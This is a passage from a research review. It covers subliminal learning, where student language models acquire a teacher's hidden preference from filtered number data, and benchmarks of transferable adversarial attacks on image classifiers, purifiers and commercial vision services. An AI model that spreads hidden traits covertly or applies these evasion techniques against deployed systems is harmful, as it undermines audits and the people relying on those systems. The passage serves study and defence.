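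*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar effect in language models. In the experiment, as summarised in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a teacher model instructed to love cats, for example, writes sequences of numbers. The researchers remove anything that isn't a number and fine-tune a student model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes names cats. The calculation above fits this case only loosely, because the teacher's preference comes from its instructions rather than from a change in its weights.

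Cloud and colleagues found that the effect requires the teacher and student to share an initialisation. *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (2026) examines why, using small networks and MNIST digits. The teacher and student start from the same random weights, and each has ten outputs for the digits and three extra ones. Training the teacher to recognise digits doesn't change the final weights leading to its extra outputs. The student learns only to match the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise, and is then tested on recognising digits with its untrained digit outputs. The paper attributes what the student learns to the common coordinates that the shared starting weights create, not to information about the digits in the extra outputs.

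Shared weights are evidently not sufficient. Nief and colleagues used the same base model for teacher and student and still found the effect fragile. They fine-tuned with LoRA, a method that freezes a model's weight matrices and adds to each one a correction of limited rank. A higher rank allows a richer correction. In a Qwen model with a preference for wolves, the share of answers that mentioned wolves depended strongly on the rank:

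| | Before fine-tuning | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that mention wolves | 8.9% | 1.0% | 20.8% | 50.4% | 22.0% |

The team found no effect in Llama 3.1. Where the effect did occur, it disappeared when they updated all the weights instead of using LoRA. It also depended on context. At rank 32, the share fell from 50.4% to 12.9% when they removed the standard introductory text that the student had seen during fine-tuning.

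Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an artifact of LoRA. That may well be true of the open models they tested, but Cloud and colleagues got their strongest and most consistent results by fine-tuning OpenAI's models through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose its fine-tuning method.

There is also evidence that a trait can pass between models with different starting weights. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) fine-tuned a teacher from the Pythia family and trained students on its output. One student was based on RedPajama-INCITE, which uses the same set of tokens but has different training data, architecture and initial weights. In all eight comparisons, students with a different base acquired the trait at least as strongly as students that shared the teacher's initialisation. The paper's explanation is that separately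 trained models come to arrange their tokens in similar ways, so this kind of transmission depends on the tokens and not on the initial weights. The student does not need the teacher's weight update, because it computes its own, in its own coordinates, from tokens that both models use.

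## Benchmarks and tests on deployed systems

The same attack on the same models can have a success rate near zero or above 70%, depending on the test setup. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used an ordinary ResNet-50 as the surrogate and three other ImageNet classifiers (ConvNeXt-B, ViT-B and Swin-B) as targets. They attacked 500 images that every model in the comparison classified correctly. The table gives average success rates across the three targets, with perturbation budgets on the 0-to-255 pixel scale.

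| Attack | Untargeted, budget 16 | Untargeted, budget 4 | Targeted, budget 16 | Targeted, budget 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent | 6.2% | 2.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| MEF | 49.4% | 8.6% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| OPS | 71.9% | 14.3% | 11.7% | 0.3% |

MEF searches for perturbations where the surrogate's loss surface is flat, and OPS combines gradients from many randomly altered versions of the attack. OPS succeeded on the surrogate at least 95% of the time in all four settings, so its low figures reflect poor transfer.

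### Budget, goal and surrogate

Many studies use the setting in the first column, an untargeted attack with a budget of 16. Wang, Zheng and colleagues argue that this overestimates transfer, because a large perturbation may spoil the image for any classifier, even if the models share no weakness. They prefer an untargeted attack with a budget of 4, or a targeted attack with a budget of 16.

Under the linear formula, a quarter of the budget produces a quarter of the rise in the target's loss, even if the two models' gradients point in exactly the same direction, so the drop from 71.9% to 14.3% doesn't show that the higher figure was inflated. The size of the perturbation alone can't explain the errors at a budget of 16, since projected gradient descent had the same limit and rarely misled the targets. Random noise of the same size, which Liu and colleagues included in their tests, would be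 a more direct way to check whether the errors came from spoiled images.

The choice of surrogate mattered as much as the budget. Projected gradient descent misled the same three targets 78% of the time, instead of 6%, when the surrogate was an adversarially trained Swin-B. Replacing the ResNet-50 with a ConvNeXt-B raised the success of OPS on ViT-B from 65% to 93%. A test with one poorly chosen surrogate can therefore make a target look much safer than it is. Fenaux and colleagues make the same criticism of benchmarks that attack defended targets only from undefended surrogates.

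### A benchmark of transfer attacks

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, reviewed more than a hundred attacks, sorted them into six families and compared those within each family under the same conditions. They used 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs and a perturbation budget of 16, with 10 steps for most untargeted attacks and 300 for targeted ones. The usual surrogate was a ResNet-50. The other models were three convolutional networks, four vision transformers and five defences.

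The table shows the untargeted attack with the highest average in each family. The paper's averages include the surrogates, which the attacks nearly always fool, so the table instead gives the average for the four transformers and the figure for one defence, an adversarially trained classifier.

| Family | What the attacks change | Best attack | Transformers | Adversarially trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
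| Input transformation | The copies of the image used to compute gradients | OPS | 94.8% | 60.9% |
| Model-related | The surrogate, or how gradients pass back through it | DRA | 82.0% | 70.8% |
| Gradient-based | How the attack combines gradients, for example with momentum | MEF | 81.6% | 47.6% |
| Generation-based | The source of the perturbation, which is a trained network | LTP | 78.9% | 41.1% |
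| Advanced objective | The loss, often to disrupt internal features | BFA | 73.5% | 44.6% |
| Ensemble | The number of surrogates | MBA | 71.0% | 48.6% |

Input transformations often beat gradient-based methods, but Wang, Ge and colleagues warn against ranking the families of attacks, because an attacker can combine methods from several of them. For instance, most attacks outside the gradient-based family already include momentum, a gradient-based technique. Attacks also differ in how much computation they need, since many recent ones compute gradients on several copies of the image at every step.

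The last column of the table overstates transfer, because the benchmark's success rate counts every wrong answer, including those the target would give without an attack. The plain iterated attack scored 39.7% on the adversarially trained classifier, but Awad and colleagues' robust ImageNet networks misclassified 31% to 41% of unaltered images. If the classifier already misclassified 38% of the benchmark's images, a score of 39.7% would mean a transfer rate of only about 3%. Existing errors rarely help a targeted attack, which needs one particular wrong label. In the targeted tests, every attack except OPS scored 0.3% or less on this classifier.

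The benchmark also shows why newer attacks can look better than they are. VMI-FGSM, an older attack that averages gradients near the image, scored 52.7%. Ten of the 21 gradient-based attacks listed after it scored lower. Wang, Ge and colleagues blame unfair comparisons in the original papers. Some papers leave out strong earlier attacks, and others compare an input transformation only with gradient-based attacks, which are often weaker.

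Some of the paper's conclusions don't match its results. The paper states that four methods for adjusting surrogate weights or controlling gradients outperform plain averaging over an ensemble. In its table, only one of the four did, scoring 67.1% against 66.8% for plain averaging, and the other three scored between 59.7% and 66.2%. The paper also states that input transformations designed for targeted attacks generally beat those designed for untargeted ones. But L2T, an untargeted method, had the highest score on targeted attacks, at 56.6%, while the best transformation designed for targeted attacks scored 41.3%.

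Results can vary between laboratories even on a common benchmark. Both teams named Wang ran OPS from a ResNet-50 with a budget of 16, using the same software library. One reports success rates of 90.6% on a ViT and 96.3% on a Swin transformer, and the other reports 65.0% and 67.2%. Errors the models made before the attack can't explain the gap, because the plain iterated attack scored only 7.5% and 15.7% on the first team's two targets. The teams may have used different versions of the networks. The second team also kept only images that all its models classified correctly, which are probably easier to classify and so harder to attack.

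Wang, Ge and colleagues recommend using the latest pretrained ResNet weights, which are more robust than the older ones, and saving perturbed images as ordinary image files before testing them. Saving rounds each pixel value to a whole number, which can change it by up to 0.5. That is 3% of a perturbation budget of 16 but 12.5% of a budget of 4.

### Defences with the same weak points

An attacker may know what kind of defence a private system uses and be able to download a public defence of the same kind. Wang, Zheng and colleagues tested whether an attack on one defence also works on others like it. Their strongest results are for purifiers, which try to remove perturbations from an image before it reaches the classifier. Some purifiers are simple, such as JPEG compression or a filter that averages neighbouring pixels. Others, including DiffPure and SSNI, add noise to the image and remove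 it with a diffusion model, a type of image generator.

Every system in this test passed the purified image to the same ordinary ResNet-50. The table gives the percentage of images that each target misclassified under a budget of 4. DDIM, in the last column, is a diffusion purifier fast enough for an attacker to compute gradients through it.

| Target's purifier | Surrogate: no purifier | Surrogate: averaging filter | Surrogate: DDIM |
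|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 (white-box) | 51.4 | 87.6 |
| Averaging filter | 31.4 | 100.0 (white-box) | 94.2 |
| JPEG compression | 19.4 | 35.8 | 82.2 |
| DiffPure | 6.0 | 7.4 | 63.6 |
| SSNI | 6.2 | 13.2 | 91.2 |

Attacks through DDIM succeeded 79.5% of the time across all eight target purifiers. The paper's figure of 80.4% also includes the classifier with no purifier. The attack may not have caused all of these errors, because accuracy on unperturbed images ranged from 87.0% to 97.8% with the purifiers in place.

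The attacker also had the exact classifier that the purifiers were protecting. Wang, Zheng and colleagues point out that this doesn't guarantee success, since attacks made with the averaging-filter surrogate almost always failed against DiffPure even though the classifier was the same. The surrogate's purifier clearly matters, but a private service would probably have a private classifier too, and these tests changed only the purifier.

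Attacks transferred much less between adversarially trained classifiers than between purifiers. With a budget of 4, perturbations made on one of four robust classifiers misled another 1.4% to 13.6% of the time, with an average of 5.8%, while white-box attacks on the same classifiers succeeded 14.2% to 42.0% of the time. Perturbations made on an ordinary ResNet-50 misled a robust ResNet-50 only 0.4% of the time. This suggests that robust classifiers have more in common with each other than with ordinary ones, but the paper's subtitle, *One Breach Exposes the Family*, describes the purifiers far better. Results for three robust image encoders, tested inside the same vision-language model, fell in between. Transferred attacks were 43% to 91% as successful as white-box attacks, which succeeded only about 13% of the time.

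To look for the cause, the team mapped the pixels to which each system is sensitive. For a classifier with input gradient $g$, the map's entry for pixel value $i$ is

$$\ell_i = \begin{cases} \mathrm{sign}(g_i) & \text{if } |g_i| > \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

with $\tau = 10^{-5}$. The cosine between two maps was consistently positive for pairs of robust classifiers and near zero for pairs that included an ordinary one. The measure is a coarser version of gradient alignment, and it fits the transfer results.

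The evidence from maps is weaker for purifiers. Computing gradients through many of them is impractical, so the team added random perturbations to an image and recorded how each pixel of the purified image responded. A pixel gets +1 if its response stays unstable, −1 if it always shifts the same way, and 0 if it hardly changes. The cosine between maps was positive for every pair of purifiers, but it can easily be positive for unrelated maps too, because these labels don't describe a direction. For example, if two maps each had +1 at an unrelated random half of the pixels and 0 at the rest, their cosine would be about 0.5.

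### Commercial image services

Papernot and colleagues had attacked classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google by 2016, and Liu and colleagues tried their own perturbations on a commercial image classifier soon afterwards. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* criticises such early tests for having too few observations for statistical analysis. It tested object recognition on Google Cloud Vision, AWS Rekognition, Alibaba's Aliyun and Baidu Cloud, and gender classification of faces on all of these except Google's service. For each task, the researchers perturbed 200 images in 180 ways, combining nine attacks with different surrogates.

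Success was harder to measure than in the laboratory because these services return several labels for each image, from their own vocabularies. The researchers listed the acceptable labels for each class by hand. For example, a baseball could count as "sports". They ignored labels with confidence below 50% for Google and Amazon and below 10% for the other two services. An image counted as misclassified if no acceptable label remained.

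The table shows object recognition results in percent. The one-step figures are the paper's regression estimates for surrogates trained from scratch on unaltered images.

| Service | Misclassified, average of all attacks | Misclassified, one-step attack | Misclassified, random noise | Surrogate's wrong label returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 23.2 | 31 | 39.1 | 10.0 |
| Baidu | 19.3 | 27 | 36.7 | 2.9 |
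| Amazon | 7.1 | 15 | 16.5 | 3.8 |
| Alibaba | 6.4 | 14 | 25.4 | 9.7 |

Average error rates on the gender task were between 3% and 12%. Companies can replace the model behind a service at any time, so any of these rates may now be out of date.

The noise results make it hard to tell how much of the attacks' success came from transferred gradients. The noise moved every pixel up or down at random by about 25 on the 0-to-255 scale. The researchers redrew it up to 1,000 times until it misled the surrogate, but didn't use the surrogate's gradient. The noise still did better on every service than the estimate for the one-step attack. Liu and colleagues had found that Gaussian noise of nearly the same size made ImageNet networks misclassify 14% to 33% of images, so some of these services' errors probably have little to do with the surrogate.

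*Transfer Attacks Revisited* instead interprets the noise results as evidence that a perturbation's Euclidean size drives transfer. Across the attacks, Euclidean size correlated with the misclassification rate at above 0.8, compared with at most 0.41 for the maximum norm. This partly supports the laboratory finding that larger budgets help. However, two attacks with the same maximum-norm budget can differ in Euclidean size, since one may change every pixel by the full amount and the other only a few.

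One-step attacks again transferred better than iterated ones. On average, the one-step sign attack's misclassification rate was 7 points higher than that of projected gradient descent, and 12 points higher than that of an attack that minimises the size of the perturbation. These differences are more reliable than the rates themselves, which include images that a service already labelled wrongly. In the 2026 benchmark, the plain one-step attack also did better than the plain iterated one, averaging 28.7% against 21.7% with the surrogate excluded. Adding momentum to the iterated attack raised its average to 33.1%, so more steps aren't always a disadvantage.

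Several other laboratory findings seemed not to hold, though the evidence against them varies in strength:

- **Targeted attacks almost never transfer.** The services returned the surrogate's wrong label for 3% to 10% of the images. But this was a much easier test than Liu and colleagues' choice among 1,000 labels, because there were only ten classes and some of the acceptable labels were broad. It also counted whatever wrong label an untargeted attack happened to produce.
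- **Simple surrogates are better.** ResNets with 18, 34 and 50 layers did equally well on object recognition, while a VGG-16 beat both shallower and deeper VGGs by about 8 points. This doesn't refute Demontis and colleagues, who mostly varied regularisation and not depth. The 13-layer and 19-layer VGGs also did no better than the 11-layer one, so the VGG-16's advantage could be a quirk of one trained network.
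- **VGG networks are the best surrogates.** No architecture was consistently best, which is less surprising given that Su and colleagues and Wu and Zhu had already disagreed about VGG.
- **A larger gap between the surrogate's top two scores helps.** The gap in raw scores was a poor guide to transfer, but the gap in probabilities was a good one. Raw scores can grow without any change in a network's answers, so they are hard to compare between surrogates.

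Pretraining made the surrogates about 5 points more accurate. On the object task, it slightly reduced how often the services misclassified images, but slightly increased how often they returned the surrogate's wrong label. On the gender task, it helped the attacks. Differences between services mattered much more, explaining 65% of the variation in misclassification rates for object recognition. The choice of attack explained another 24%, and the surrogate's pretraining, training data and depth together explained about 1%. All the surrogates in that analysis were ResNets with 18 to 50 layers, so the result doesn't rule out large gains from a very different surrogate.

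Images that the surrogate misclassified before the attack were better starting points than images it classified correctly. Many laboratory tests exclude these misclassified images, so their transfer rates may understate the risk from an attacker who can choose the image.

### Publishing weights and defences

Publishing a model's weights lets anyone attack it directly. For the four robust classifiers tested by Wang, Zheng and colleagues, this would raise the average success rate of projected gradient descent at a budget of 4 from 5.8% to 30.2%. Keeping weights secret protects an ordinary model much less against larger perturbations. At a budget of 16, OPS attacks generated on a ConvNeXt-B misled other ordinary classifiers 95.5% of the time without access to their weights. The purifier results suggest that publishing a defence can also expose other systems that use a similar one.

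A company could instead keep its weights secret and disclose only whether its model has a defence. Fenaux and colleagues estimated the cost of this disclosure from tests of nine attacks on 181 models. In the game described earlier, where each side chooses between an undefended and a defended model, the attacker's payoff is the target's error rate. For one attack on ImageNet, VNI-FGSM, the payoffs were:

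| | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended surrogate | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended surrogate | 34.84% | 36.41% |

If the defender announces that its model is defended, the attacker uses a defended surrogate and the error rate is 36.41%. A secretive defender can do slightly better by sometimes using an undefended model. Let $q$ be the probability that it does so. The best $q$ makes the two surrogates equally useful to the attacker:

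$$58.16q + 30.01(1-q) = 34.84q + 36.41(1-q)$$

This gives $q \approx 0.215$ and an error rate of 36.07%, so disclosure raises the defender's error rate by 0.34 percentage points. In the 11 of 18 combinations of attack and dataset where disclosure helped the attacker, the increase ranged from 0.02 to 1.04 points. When the attacker could also choose among the nine attacks, the increase was zero on CIFAR-10 and 0.18 points on ImageNet.

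An open defender suffers these losses because it can't choose at random in this game. In a zero-sum game, the defender could publish the value of $q$ without loss if it kept the result of each random choice secret, because an attacker who knew the policy still couldn't do better than 36.07%. The loss therefore comes from revealing which type of model is in use, and it is small in these tests.

The game also assumes that every input comes from an attacker. Without an attack, the undefended ImageNet models had an average error rate of 24.2%, and the defended ones 28.3%. Suppose that a fraction $a$ of inputs carry VNI-FGSM perturbations and that the attacker knows which type of model it faces. The undefended model's error rate is then $24.2 + 33.9a$ and the defended model's is $28.3 + 8.1a$, so the undefended model makes fewer errors if less than about 16% of inputs are attacks. If all errors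 are equally harmful, a service that is rarely attacked is harmed far more by the defence's 4-point loss of accuracy than by disclosing that it has a defence.
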